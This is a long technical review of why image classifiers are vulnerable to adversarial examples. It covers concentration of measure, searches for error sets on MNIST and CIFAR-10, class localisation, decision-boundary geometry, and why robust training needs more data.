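The proofs that tie vulnerability to test error assume that data concentrate the way points on a high-dimensional sphere do. If photographs concentrate this way, a classifier with 1% error has an error close to almost every photograph, whatever the shape of its error set. Otherwise, the distance to the nearest error can depend heavily on that shape. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs exactly, but researchers can search a sample for an error set that stays far from most of the data. If they find one, test error alone doesn't force errors to be close.

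### A half-space of errors in MNIST

Gilmer and colleagues tried this on MNIST, whose grey pictures have 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 coordinates. Points on a sphere vary equally in every direction, so all half-spaces with the same probability are equally far from a typical point. MNIST pictures vary mostly along about 100 directions and very little along the rest. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the direction of greatest variance and placed a flat boundary across it so that 1% of the training pictures lay beyond the boundary. They counted everything beyond it as an error, then used the test pictures to measure the error rate and the average distance to the nearest error.

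| Error set | Test error | Average L2 distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space across the direction of greatest variance | 1% | 6.59 |
| Half-space across a direction of low variance | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Errors of an ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Errors of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 1.4% | about 5.0 |

A distance of 6.59 is large, since an average MNIST digit is only about 9 from an all-black picture. If the data were Gaussian, with MNIST's total variance spread evenly over all 784 directions, no error set with 1% probability could be more than about 0.6 from the average picture. The half-space in the second row has a hundredth as many errors as the one in the first, yet it is nearly eighty times closer.

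The two networks show the same thing with errors that training produced. Madry and colleagues' network makes twice as many errors as the ordinary one, but its errors are nearly four times as far away. Its distance of 5.0 comes from attacks, and Gilmer and colleagues expect the true distance to be somewhat smaller, but even half of 5.0 would be nearly twice the ordinary network's 1.3. They conclude that robustness on MNIST can improve further before test error has to fall.

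### Searching for the best error set

One half-space shows what is possible on one dataset, but other error sets may be better. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general method for finding them. The method looks for the set with probability at least α whose ε-neighbourhood has the lowest probability, h. Any classifier with a test error of at least α then has robust accuracy of at most 1 − h.

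They can't try every set, so they search simple families of sets. For L∞ distance, they group the pictures in the densest parts of the data into clusters, draw a box around each cluster and count everything outside the boxes as an error. An error set that reached into a dense cluster would be a poor choice, because its neighbourhood would quickly take in the whole cluster. For L2 distance, they build the error set from balls centred on training pictures, adding one ball at a time. They measure both results on pictures they didn't use in the search.

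Apart from sampling error, any set the search finds proves that the ceiling on robust accuracy is at least as high as that set allows. If the search fails, a better set may still exist. The method can therefore rule out concentration as the cause of a network's vulnerability, but can't confirm that it is the cause.

On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set containing 14.2% of the test images, with 29.2% of the images within an L∞ distance of 8/255 from it. Madry and colleagues' network had a similar test error, 12.7%, but attacks of that size raised its error to 53.0%. On MNIST, the best set contained 1.35% of the test images, and 8.3% were within a distance of 0.3 from it. Attacks of that size raised the MNIST network's error from 1.2% to 10.7%. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that this network was close to the limit on robustness.

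That conclusion lasted only until Prescott, Zhang and Evans replaced the boxes with half-spaces in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021). The L∞ distance from a picture to a half-space is small if the boundary depends on many pixels, because an adversary can shift them all at once. They therefore looked for directions that depend mainly on a few pixels but along which the data vary widely.

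They tested the half-space method on Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, where the answer is known. If a set contains half the data, the set and all points within one standard deviation of it must have a total probability of at least 84.13%. The half-space search found a set for which this total was 84.18%. For every set the box method found, the same neighbourhood covered all the test points. Half-spaces also did much better than boxes on image datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing.

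| Dataset and L∞ distance | Minimum error rate | Smallest neighbourhood found with boxes | Smallest found with half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 5% | 10.2% | 5.6% |

So a classifier with about 5% error on CIFAR-10 could in principle have 93.7% robust accuracy. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration isn't an important reason existing classifiers are vulnerable on these datasets. They add that such a classifier may be impossible to learn, because they constructed it by changing the true labels inside the half-space.

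However, the L∞ results are weaker evidence about photographs than they seem, because even data spread evenly over the cube of possible pictures would pass this test. Suppose a classifier on such data was wrong whenever one particular pixel value was above 0.95. Its test error would be 5%, and an adversary who could shift every pixel by 8/255 would raise that to only 8.1%, however many dimensions there were.

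L2 distance is a better test. If data filled the cube evenly, the isoperimetric inequality that Shafahi and colleagues use would put at least 34% of the data within an L2 distance of 0.49 of any error set with 5% probability. On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set containing 5.1% of the data that grew to only 5.8% when expanded by that distance. The shape of the error set can therefore matter far more for real photographs than it would for data that filled the cube evenly.

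### Errors that a classifier would plausibly make

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that these searches ignore the labels. Suppose the data form two Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The error set with the smallest neighbourhood is a half-space at the far end of one cluster, where every input clearly belongs to that cluster's class. A learned classifier would be least likely to go wrong there, since most of its errors would be in the ambiguous region between the clusters.

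To take this into account, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. They define a picture's label uncertainty as

1 − (share of people choosing the official label) + (largest share choosing any other label).

A picture's uncertainty score is 0 if everyone agrees with its official label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. A picture labeled "cat" scores 0.8 if 60% of people call it a cat and 40% call it a dog. More than 80% of the pictures score below 0.1, but the pictures that leading robust networks misclassified had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, so these networks do tend to misclassify ambiguous pictures.

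Zhang and Evans then repeated the search but allowed only error sets with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For classifiers with at least 8% test error, this lowered the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy at 8/255 from 90% to 82%. The best adversarially trained network at the time reached 66% robust accuracy with about the same test error.

Requiring plausible errors therefore explains part of the gap, but at least 16 percentage points remain. The true ceiling may be higher than 82%, because this search could also have missed better sets. The most ambiguous pictures don't explain much of the networks' vulnerability either. When Zhang and Evans let one network decline to answer on the 2% of pictures with uncertainty above 0.7, its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

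### What a robust classifier requires of the data

These studies examine how robust a classifier can be on a given dataset. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) instead ask what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. They conclude that at least one class must be localised, meaning that nearly all its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They call such a class "concentrated", a term that is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.

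In their theorem, the inputs lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, and a classifier has robust accuracy of at least 1 − δ at L2 distance ε. For some class, a set S then contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability and has a volume of at most

C·e^(−nε),

where C is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that class's label. If all K classes are equally common, every class is localised in this way, with Kδ in place of δ.

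The proof concerns the inputs whose label an adversary can't change, which lie inside the region for their class, more than ε from its edge. Widening a high-dimensional ball slightly multiplies its volume many times over, so removing a layer of thickness ε takes away nearly all of it. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a theorem about the volume of thickened sets, no shape inside the ball of radius 1 can keep a larger share of its volume than the ball itself after losing a layer of that thickness. The robust inputs must therefore fit into a tiny volume, even though they make up nearly the whole class.

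Localisation alone isn't enough for robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues add a condition on how far apart the classes are. If each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own small set, and at most γ of its probability within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then there is a classifier with robust accuracy of at least 1 − δ − γ. This classifier gives each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set, except points that are also within ε of another class's set.

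Their example uses a high-dimensional sphere. One class surrounds a point P, and its members are equally likely to be at any distance from 0 to 0.1 from P, measured along the surface. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 from P makes no errors, but an adversary who can move points by up to 0.01 can still push a tenth of the first class across it.

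In 500 dimensions, moving the boundary out to 45° from P gives a far more robust classifier. Almost the whole second class lies near the equator, about 90° from P, so nearly every input in both classes is now more than 0.6 from the boundary. The new classifier misclassifies a fraction of about 10⁻⁷⁷ of the second class, which makes it slightly less accurate than the first. Shafahi and colleagues' bound also does not constrain the small class, because that class's density grows without limit near P.

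Pal and colleagues prove only that a robust classifier exists, and in general they give no way to find one. Their theorem therefore doesn't conflict with results showing that robust classifiers can be very hard to compute.

### How little space the classes take up

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real image classes are localised and whether this changes with resolution. Their datasets were photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30) and pictures from ten AI image generators (ResynthDB), where the task is to identify which generator made each picture. They shrank each original to several sizes, which changed the number of dimensions but not the subject matter.

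To estimate a class's volume, they drew the smallest box around all its pictures, with its sides along the principal component directions. They summarised the volume as an exponent,

λ = −ln(volume)/n,

so the volume is e^(−λn), in units where the cube of possible pictures has a volume of 1. The table gives the average over the classes in each dataset.

| Dataset | λ at 32 × 32 pixels | λ at 64 × 64 | λ at 96 × 96 |
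|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For VegSeed, the typical side of the box shrinks from about 0.45 to 0.054, while the cube's sides stay at 1. With exponents this large, Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee for perturbations the size of those that fool real networks.

These exponents easily meet Pal and colleagues' condition. A mean squared change of 0.0001 per pixel value means a typical change of 0.01. By the same volume argument, robustness to changes of this size requires an exponent of at least about 0.04 at any resolution. The lowest exponent that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report for any class is 0.66.

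But the exact values are doubtful because the researchers had too few photographs. A 96 by 96 colour picture has 27,648 coordinates, and VegSeed has only 300 pictures per class. Those 300 pictures lie in a flat slice of at most 299 dimensions, which has no volume in the full space. The researchers therefore made at least 30,000 pictures per class by rotating, flipping, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. This gives the box some volume, but how much depends heavily on the alterations they chose. They describe the extra pictures as a numerical device and don't claim that the pictures represent the true distribution.

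The box may be too small, since new photographs of the same subjects could fall outside it. But most of the space inside the box probably contains no realistic pictures, so the class may take up much less space than the box does.

We also can't infer much about how robust a classifier could be from the rise in λ with resolution. Neighbouring pixels are more alike in a larger copy of a picture, which makes the box thinner in many directions. In the extreme case, copying every pixel into a block of identical pixels gives a class with zero volume and an infinite exponent. Shafahi and colleagues proved that such copying doesn't change the limit on robustness, except that L2 distances grow in proportion to the width of the picture.

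The boxes also don't show whether the classes are far enough apart to meet Pal and colleagues' second condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that checking this for real images is generally intractable. Yang and colleagues measured class separation in samples, but that is only indirect evidence.

### Larger pictures, smaller changes

If localisation made networks robust, attacks should not get easier as resolution rises. To test this, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks across four architectures, four resolutions and the three datasets. For each combination they trained a standard network and one with each of three defences: adversarial training, JPEG compression and removal of noise from the input. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value that an attack needed to fool a network on 90% of the pictures it had labelled correctly.

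The table gives this figure for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions, along with the equivalent L2 distance.

| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | L2 distance, 64 × 64 | L2 distance, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.93 | 1.2 |

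The researchers conclude that attacks get easier as resolution rises. The L2 distances grew, but larger images have more pixels, so the same change at every pixel gives an L2 distance 6.25 times as large at 400 by 400 as at 64 by 64. The mean squared change would have stayed the same if resolution made no difference, and would have fallen by a factor of 39 if errors stayed at a fixed L2 distance, as the bounds for an evenly filled cube suggest. It fell by factors of about 15, 6 and 23.

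More pixels don't in themselves force a classifier to be more vulnerable, so the larger pictures' geometry can't easily explain this fall. A classifier for 256 by 256 pictures could average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the result to a robust 64 by 64 network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an adversary would need at least as large a change as against the small network. For Food-30 that change is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, while the best network trained on 256 by 256 pictures could withstand only 8.7 × 10⁻⁵. The combined classifier would probably be less accurate, since networks for smaller pictures usually had lower accuracy, and the small network might do slightly worse on averaged pictures than on the ones it was trained for.

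Shafahi and colleagues saw something similar when they enlarged MNIST pictures by copying pixels. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool as the pictures grew. With adversarial training, the L2 distance that a network could withstand doubled each time the width doubled, which is how their theorem predicts the limit on robustness will grow. They also compared 56 by 56 MNIST pictures with CIFAR-10, which has almost the same number of dimensions. Networks for CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable, even with adversarial training, which the researchers attribute partly to the greater variety of the photographs.

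In the 2026 experiments, adversarial training didn't stop the fall. This may be partly because the networks had few training pictures, only 240 per class in VegSeed and 400 in Food-30. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

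## What the error regions of trained networks look like

For photographs, a network's errors could all lie far from most pictures, so the distance from a picture to the nearest error depends on which errors training produces. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" close to nearly every picture, like tiny dots scattered all over a sheet of paper.

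Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that this guess does not explain how a network would create the pockets. Memorising wrong labels can create some, but Paleka and Sanyal estimate that it creates far too few to fill the input space. Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that the decision boundary tilts, so that it runs close to the data in directions where the data vary little.

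A tilted boundary can put errors near every input without any pockets. Suppose all inputs lie on a horizontal line, and a point's true label depends only on whether it is left or right of the line's midpoint. Any straight boundary that crosses the line at the midpoint has zero test error. A vertical boundary produces no errors anywhere, but with a boundary at 5° to the line, an input at distance 1 from the midpoint is only 0.087 from an error. These errors fill two endless wedges that touch the data only at the midpoint.

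### Slices through the boundary

To see the shape of the error regions, Ford and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the input space, which has 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10. Each slice passed through three points: a test picture, a noisy copy that the network got wrong, and an error found by PGD. For one CIFAR-10 picture, they used noise that moved the copies a distance of about 2.2, and the network labelled 0.21% of them "frog". PGD found an error much closer to the picture, at a distance of 0.159. In the slice, both errors lay in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. For an error rate of 0.21%, the flat-boundary formula predicts an error at a distance of about 0.115. (The paper gives 0.081, which would fit a rate of about 2%.) A slice through an ImageNet picture of a panda looked similar.

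This is evidence against isolated specks, because if the errors were isolated, noise and an attack would usually reach different ones. Errors that are connected within a slice are also connected in the full space, but regions that look separate in a slice may be connected outside it.

A straight edge in one slice also doesn't show how the boundary curves in the thousands of other directions. The slice misses the much closer error that another attack found for the panda. Other slices in Ford and colleagues' paper have more complicated boundaries. A half-space therefore describes the errors well near some pictures, at some scales.

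In the slices that Gilmer and colleagues drew for their 500-dimensional spheres, the boundary's appearance depended heavily on the directions chosen. Along two random directions, it looked nearly perfect. When they replaced one of these with the direction of a very bad adversarial example, the boundary stretched so far that the network confidently classified some points as "inner" at more than distance 2 from the centre, although the outer sphere's radius is only 1.3. The slice where the network got the entire outer circle wrong used the directions of two very bad adversarial examples, yet the network's overall error rate was less than one in 10 million.

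An error region can contain a whole circle and still be this rare because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere is far from any given circle. In 500 dimensions, the share of the sphere within an angle θ of a circle around its centre is (sin θ)⁴⁹⁸. If the errors were all the points within 75° of the circle, they would make up about one thirty-millionth of the sphere, so 10 million random points would probably include none of them. But a typical point is 87° from the circle, so it would have to move only 12° to reach an error.

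### How many directions lead to an error

A picture with one error nearby lowers robust accuracy as much as a picture with a great many. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, proposed a measure that separates the two cases, called adversarial sparsity. For L2 distance, they pick a random direction and restrict an attack to changes of length 0.5 within a certain angle of that direction. They find the smallest angle at which the attack succeeds and average it over 100 random directions.

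For L∞ distance, they shift every coordinate up or down at random by 8/255. The attack can then set the direction of the shift for a randomly selected group of coordinates, and they measure how large the group must be to cause an error. Both averages cover only pictures that an unrestricted attack can turn into errors. The table gives their results for three kinds of training on CIFAR-10. Where training was adversarial, the results for the two distance measures come from separate networks.

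| Training | Robust accuracy, L2 | Average angle | Robust accuracy, L∞ | Coordinates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 10° | 0% | 57 |
| Adversarial, small network | 67.3% | 32° | 47.2% | 277 |
| Adversarial, large network with extra data | 82.3% | 33° | 62.9% | 213 |

An adversary attacking the standard network needs to control only 57 of the 3,072 coordinates, on average, if the rest shift at random. The two adversarially trained networks have almost the same sparsity by the L2 measure, although their robust accuracy differs by 15 percentage points. By the L∞ measure, the more accurate one has lower sparsity, which suggests that there are more errors around its vulnerable pictures. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first fixes the pictures with few errors nearby, which leaves the harder ones in the average.

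The angle doesn't directly give the share of directions that lead to an error. If the boundary near a picture were flat, an angle of 10° would put the boundary about 0.09 away, and only about one direction in 10²³ would reach an error within a distance of 0.5. At 32°, the share would be about one in 10²¹⁷. That is why random changes of this size almost never cause an error, even where an attack easily finds one.

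Sparsity also can't distinguish one large error region from many tiny ones. An angle of 10° would also be consistent with about 10²³⁰⁰ isolated errors scattered evenly over all directions. Olivier and Raj acknowledge that comparing two networks by this measure assumes that their error regions have similar radii. For an ordinary network, the slices make one large region more plausible.

### Class regions in images of noise

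All these measurements start from an input that the data distribution can produce. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli looked at the rest of the cube of possible pictures in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026). For each class, they studied the region where a network gives that class a probability above 0.9, which they call the network's "perceptual manifold" for the class.

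To sample the region, the researchers started with an image of pure noise, with every coordinate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then changed the image in small steps, each in the direction that raised the probability of a class such as "cat" fastest, and reset any coordinate that left the permitted range to the nearest limit. They stopped once the probability passed 0.9. Repeating this with fresh noise gave a collection of images that the network classified as cats with high confidence. For ordinary networks, these images still looked like noise.

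The researchers estimated the dimension of each collection with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, this is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

It equals 1 if the samples vary in only one direction, and 3,072 if they vary equally in 3,072 directions. The table compares class regions with natural images of the same classes. It includes CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. For CLIP, the researchers used a threshold on the match instead of a probability.

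| Network | Coordinates | Dimension of class regions | Dimension of natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

A second method, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave a dimension of about 20 for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the standard network's class regions. This method underestimates high dimensions unless it has an enormous number of samples. CLIP's regions were just as large for a prompt of meaningless letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

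Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension to distance with a simple model. They replace the class region with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point in the cube to the ellipsoid is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term arises because each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the distance left to cover within the ellipsoid's own dimensions. For D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 when d is small and about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. That lowers the distance from about 22 to about 7. But 7 is still more than forty times the distance at which Ford and colleagues found their "frog" error, so the model at best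 shows the direction of the effect.

The researchers then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. As predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had class regions that were lower in dimension and farther from random noise. The average participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones. The regions were only slightly closer to photographs of other classes than to noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for deer, dogs and horses had dimensions of only 80 to 140, and some samples from them were recognisable as those animals. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become robust unless the dimension of their class regions comes down to that of human concepts.

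The correlation may come partly from the sampling method. The starting noise already varies equally in all 3,072 coordinates, with a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, in each. For standard networks, the variances of the finished samples also cluster around 0.1, as expected if the search barely changed the noise. With a robust network, the search has to change the image more, which leaves less of the original noise and lowers the measured dimension. The 0.9 threshold also matters, because it is much more restrictive for robust networks, which typically give only 60% to 70% probability to photographs they label correctly.

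A region can have a high dimension and still take up little space. A network can't give two classes a probability above 0.9 at once, so its ten class regions don't overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of image space. They can't all fill nearly all of it, which is how the paper describes a standard network's class region. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the dimension of 10 describes only photographs of cats. People would also call other images cats, such as a photograph of a cat with faint noise added in any direction.

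The short searches do show that in an ordinary network, every class region comes close to almost any image, including noise. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) treats something similar as a natural by-product of dividing a high-dimensional space into a limited number of labelled regions. These regions lie mostly where no photograph falls, so they add almost nothing to test error. The standard CIFAR-10 network labels 94.8% of test photographs correctly, and would do so however it labelled noise. But where the "cat" region passes close to a photograph of a dog, it contains errors that an adversary can use.

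### Errors on and off the image manifold

Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, so researchers often picture them as lying on or near a low-dimensional surface, the image manifold. If errors lie mostly off this surface, attacks that stay on it should usually fail. This is hard to test with photographs because nobody knows exactly where the surface is. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) therefore tests a network that classifies computer-drawn curves by whether they cross themselves. Each drawing is generated from 1,200 random numbers. Changing these numbers gives another valid drawing, and a program can compute its true label.

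After training on 66 million drawings of 60 by 60 pixels, a network labelled 98.75% of new ones correctly. An attack that changed the pixels by an L2 distance of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced its accuracy to 12.9%. Kindermans and Staats then let the attack change only the 1,200 numbers that define each drawing, which kept it on the manifold of possible drawings. Accuracy stayed at 94.8% even at the most damaging of nine attack sizes, so this restriction removed more than 90% of the adversarial errors.

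The network's ordinary mistakes were mostly on hard drawings. A very small change to the 1,200 numbers could reverse the true label for 53% of the misclassified test drawings, compared with 6% of all drawings. But the pixel attack succeeded on easy and hard drawings alike. So the test errors and the errors an adversary could use were mostly in different places.

Training on noisy drawings raised accuracy under the pixel attack from 12.9% to 92.8%, and most of the remaining errors were on hard cases. Kindermans and Staats interpret this training as thickening the manifold until it includes the attacked drawings. Their result also fits Ford and colleagues' slices, because noisy copies, like attacked pictures, leave the manifold and can end up in the same error region.

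Noise training helped much less in the networks Ford and colleagues trained on photographs. Kindermans and Staats point out that ImageNet has far fewer pictures than their training set and that many of its labels are ambiguous. Their defence also weakened when they doubled the width of the drawings, with accuracy under attack falling to 88.5% for the same change per pixel.

An attack can sometimes find errors without leaving the data surface, as Gilmer and colleagues' attack did on the spheres. But a sphere in 500 dimensions is a 499-dimensional surface, so an adversary who stays on it loses only one of the 500 directions, whereas having to stay on a low-dimensional image manifold rules out most of them.

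### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a reason for errors to lie just off the manifold. If all photographs lay on a flat sheet floating in a box, with cats and dogs in separate patches, a network could separate them with vertical walls. According to Shamir and colleagues, training instead pulls the boundary close to the whole sheet, then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that it passes just below the cats and just above the dogs. Every photograph is then on the correct side, but moving a cat slightly downward takes it across the boundary, and the network misclassifies it. The errors fill large spaces above and below the sheet.

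These two stages appeared in small networks trained on data lying on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. For a CIFAR-10 network, the only possible measurement was the average distance from test images to the decision boundary, which fell quickly at first and then fluctuated, as the account predicts.

The account also offers another explanation of Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with wrongly labelled pictures. Suppose the first network's boundary passes just below the cats. The attack moves each cat down through it, and the researchers label the result "dog". A second network trained on these pictures must put its boundary just above the altered cats, close to the first boundary. Unaltered cats are above the new boundary, so the second network calls them cats.

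For real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. They compared attacks that could move only along the manifold with attacks that could move only at right angles to it. The table shows how far each attack moved the image to reach an error, divided by the distance for an unrestricted attack. The last column, added for comparison, gives the ratio expected along the manifold if the boundary were flat and faced in a random direction.

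| Dataset | Dimensions of manifold and of pictures | Attack at right angles | Attack along manifold | Along manifold, randomly oriented flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 1.03 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 1.01 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 1.02 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The large difference between the two attacks' distances doesn't show that the boundary stays close to the manifold, though Shamir and colleagues take it as support for their account. A flat boundary unrelated to the manifold would give a similar difference, because most directions in image space are nearly at right angles to any low-dimensional surface. Staying on the manifold increased the attack's distance by more than this only on CIFAR-10.

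The approximation is also crude. On CIFAR-10, reconstructions were on average 7.88 away from their originals, about 26 times the distance at which an unrestricted attack found an error. Shamir and colleagues do not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, though they hope that the manifold's common shape will help explain it.

Later theory supports the more general idea that unused directions matter. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) credits two other papers with proving a link between vulnerability and the difference in dimension between the data and the input space. Its own explanation also involves how well the classes separate along the data manifold.

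### Large regions that darts miss

The commenter contrasted many tiny dots of error with a few big ones. On a flat sheet, a big dot is easy to hit at random, but in image space an error region can be vast and still have negligible probability. It can pass close to nearly every photograph while containing almost none of them. The evidence from trained networks fits regions of this kind better than it fits scattered specks, though the direct evidence that errors are connected comes from a few slices of image space.

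The link between test error and adversarial distance is weaker for photographs, because test pictures detect an error region only where it crosses the data, while an adversary can use any part of it that comes close to the data. Training can therefore remove most of the mistakes on test pictures while leaving the rest of the region in place.

Measuring the smallest change that corrects a mistake, as the commenter proposes, could tell us something about these regions. Olivier and Raj define a similar quantity, the "local adversarial radius", but do not measure it, and Tao and colleagues tested only one limit on the size of the change. Even a full set of measurements would need careful interpretation, because a mistake that a small change corrects may lie in a small region or near the edge of an enormous one, as with the cap on the spheres.

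## Whether accurate models are more robust, and whether robustness needs its own research

If test images reveal an error region only where it overlaps the data distribution, a network could become more accurate without becoming harder to attack. Researchers have tested this by comparing networks that differ in design, amount of training data or training method, and the results depend on which of these varies.

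### Nine thousand small networks

The strong correlation that catherio cited on LessWrong probably comes from *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk et al., 2017). A search program that learned from its earlier results proposed 9,360 network designs for CIFAR-10. The researchers trained each network for ten passes through 25,000 pictures, half of them adversarially altered, and then attacked it with a single gradient step of size 8/255. Networks with higher clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered pictures) also did better under attack, while the number of weights mattered much less. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that larger networks had seemed more robust in earlier work because they were more accurate.

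Some of this correlation is unavoidable. A network that gets 40% of clean pictures right can't have more than 40% robust accuracy, so a design that learned little in ten passes did badly on both measures. The networks were all trained on adversarial examples, so the comparison doesn't show how accuracy alone affects robustness. Even among networks with more than 85% clean accuracy, robust accuracy varied by 22 percentage points, though most values were close together (standard deviation 2.6 points).

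The researchers used a similar search, with PGD examples in training, to find a design that lost less accuracy in exchange for robustness. It had 93.2% accuracy on clean inputs and 50.1% under PGD, compared with 87.3% and 50.0% for Madry and colleagues' network.

They also measured how much accuracy fell as the permitted change, ε, grew. When ε was very small, the drop was roughly proportional to ε in every network they tried, including a linear model and a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. The perimeter formula predicts this pattern, but some networks can still be more vulnerable than others because the amount of data along the boundary can differ greatly between them.

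### The same network with more data

Comparing models with different designs mixes the effect of accuracy with the effects of their other differences. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, kept the design fixed and varied the number of training pictures from 250 to 40,000. For one dataset, they used a program to randomly shift, rotate, resize and slant the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. Their pixel attack could change every pixel in these pictures by up to 0.3 of its range, while their on-manifold attack could change only the letter's position, angle, size and slant, so it always produced a picture that the program could have drawn.

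With more training pictures, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell. The pixel attack's success rate barely changed, except in adversarially trained networks. The researchers saw the same pattern with handwritten characters and, less clearly, with pictures of clothing, where they had to approximate the manifold with an image generator. A change of 0.3 per pixel is large, so the pixel attack might have succeeded too often for any improvement to show. But in a test on portraits, the average size of the change that fooled the network didn't depend on accuracy either.

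Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness to on-manifold attacks is essentially the same as ordinary accuracy on new data. The one-problem view is therefore right about errors on the manifold. But the pixel attack mostly found errors off the manifold, almost at right angles to it, and more data didn't remove those. Kindermans and Staats's experiment with computer-drawn curves supports the same conclusion.

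Training against on-manifold attacks also improved accuracy on unaltered pictures, especially when there were few training pictures. On the real datasets, training on the worst shifts and rotations helped more than training on random ones. So work on robustness can make a classifier more accurate if the adversary's changes also occur in ordinary pictures. Adversarial training against the pixel attack needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many pictures as ordinary training to reach the same accuracy on unaltered pictures.

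### Why robust training needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can require far more examples than accuracy. In a simple version of their task, each input has 3,072 coordinates, whose averages form a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s in one class and the opposite pattern in the other. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4.8 almost hides the difference between the classes in any single coordinate.

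A learner can classify new inputs after seeing only one labelled example. It multiplies each coordinate of the new input by the matching coordinate of the example and adds the products. If the sum is positive, it gives the new input the example's label. This is right about 99% of the time, because the small agreements add up over 3,072 coordinates.

But the template is mostly noise, and an adversary who knows it can move every coordinate in the direction that lowers the sum. Averaging several examples (after reversing the signs of those from the opposite class) removes some of the noise. The table shows how this averaging changes test error and robust accuracy when the adversary can move each coordinate by 0.5.

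| Examples averaged | Test error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1% | about 1% |
| 5 | about one in 2 million | about 60% |
| 14 | less than one in a trillion | about 99% |

For a fixed perturbation size, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy if the noise grows at the right rate. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can achieve robustness with far fewer examples, whatever kind of classifier it produces.

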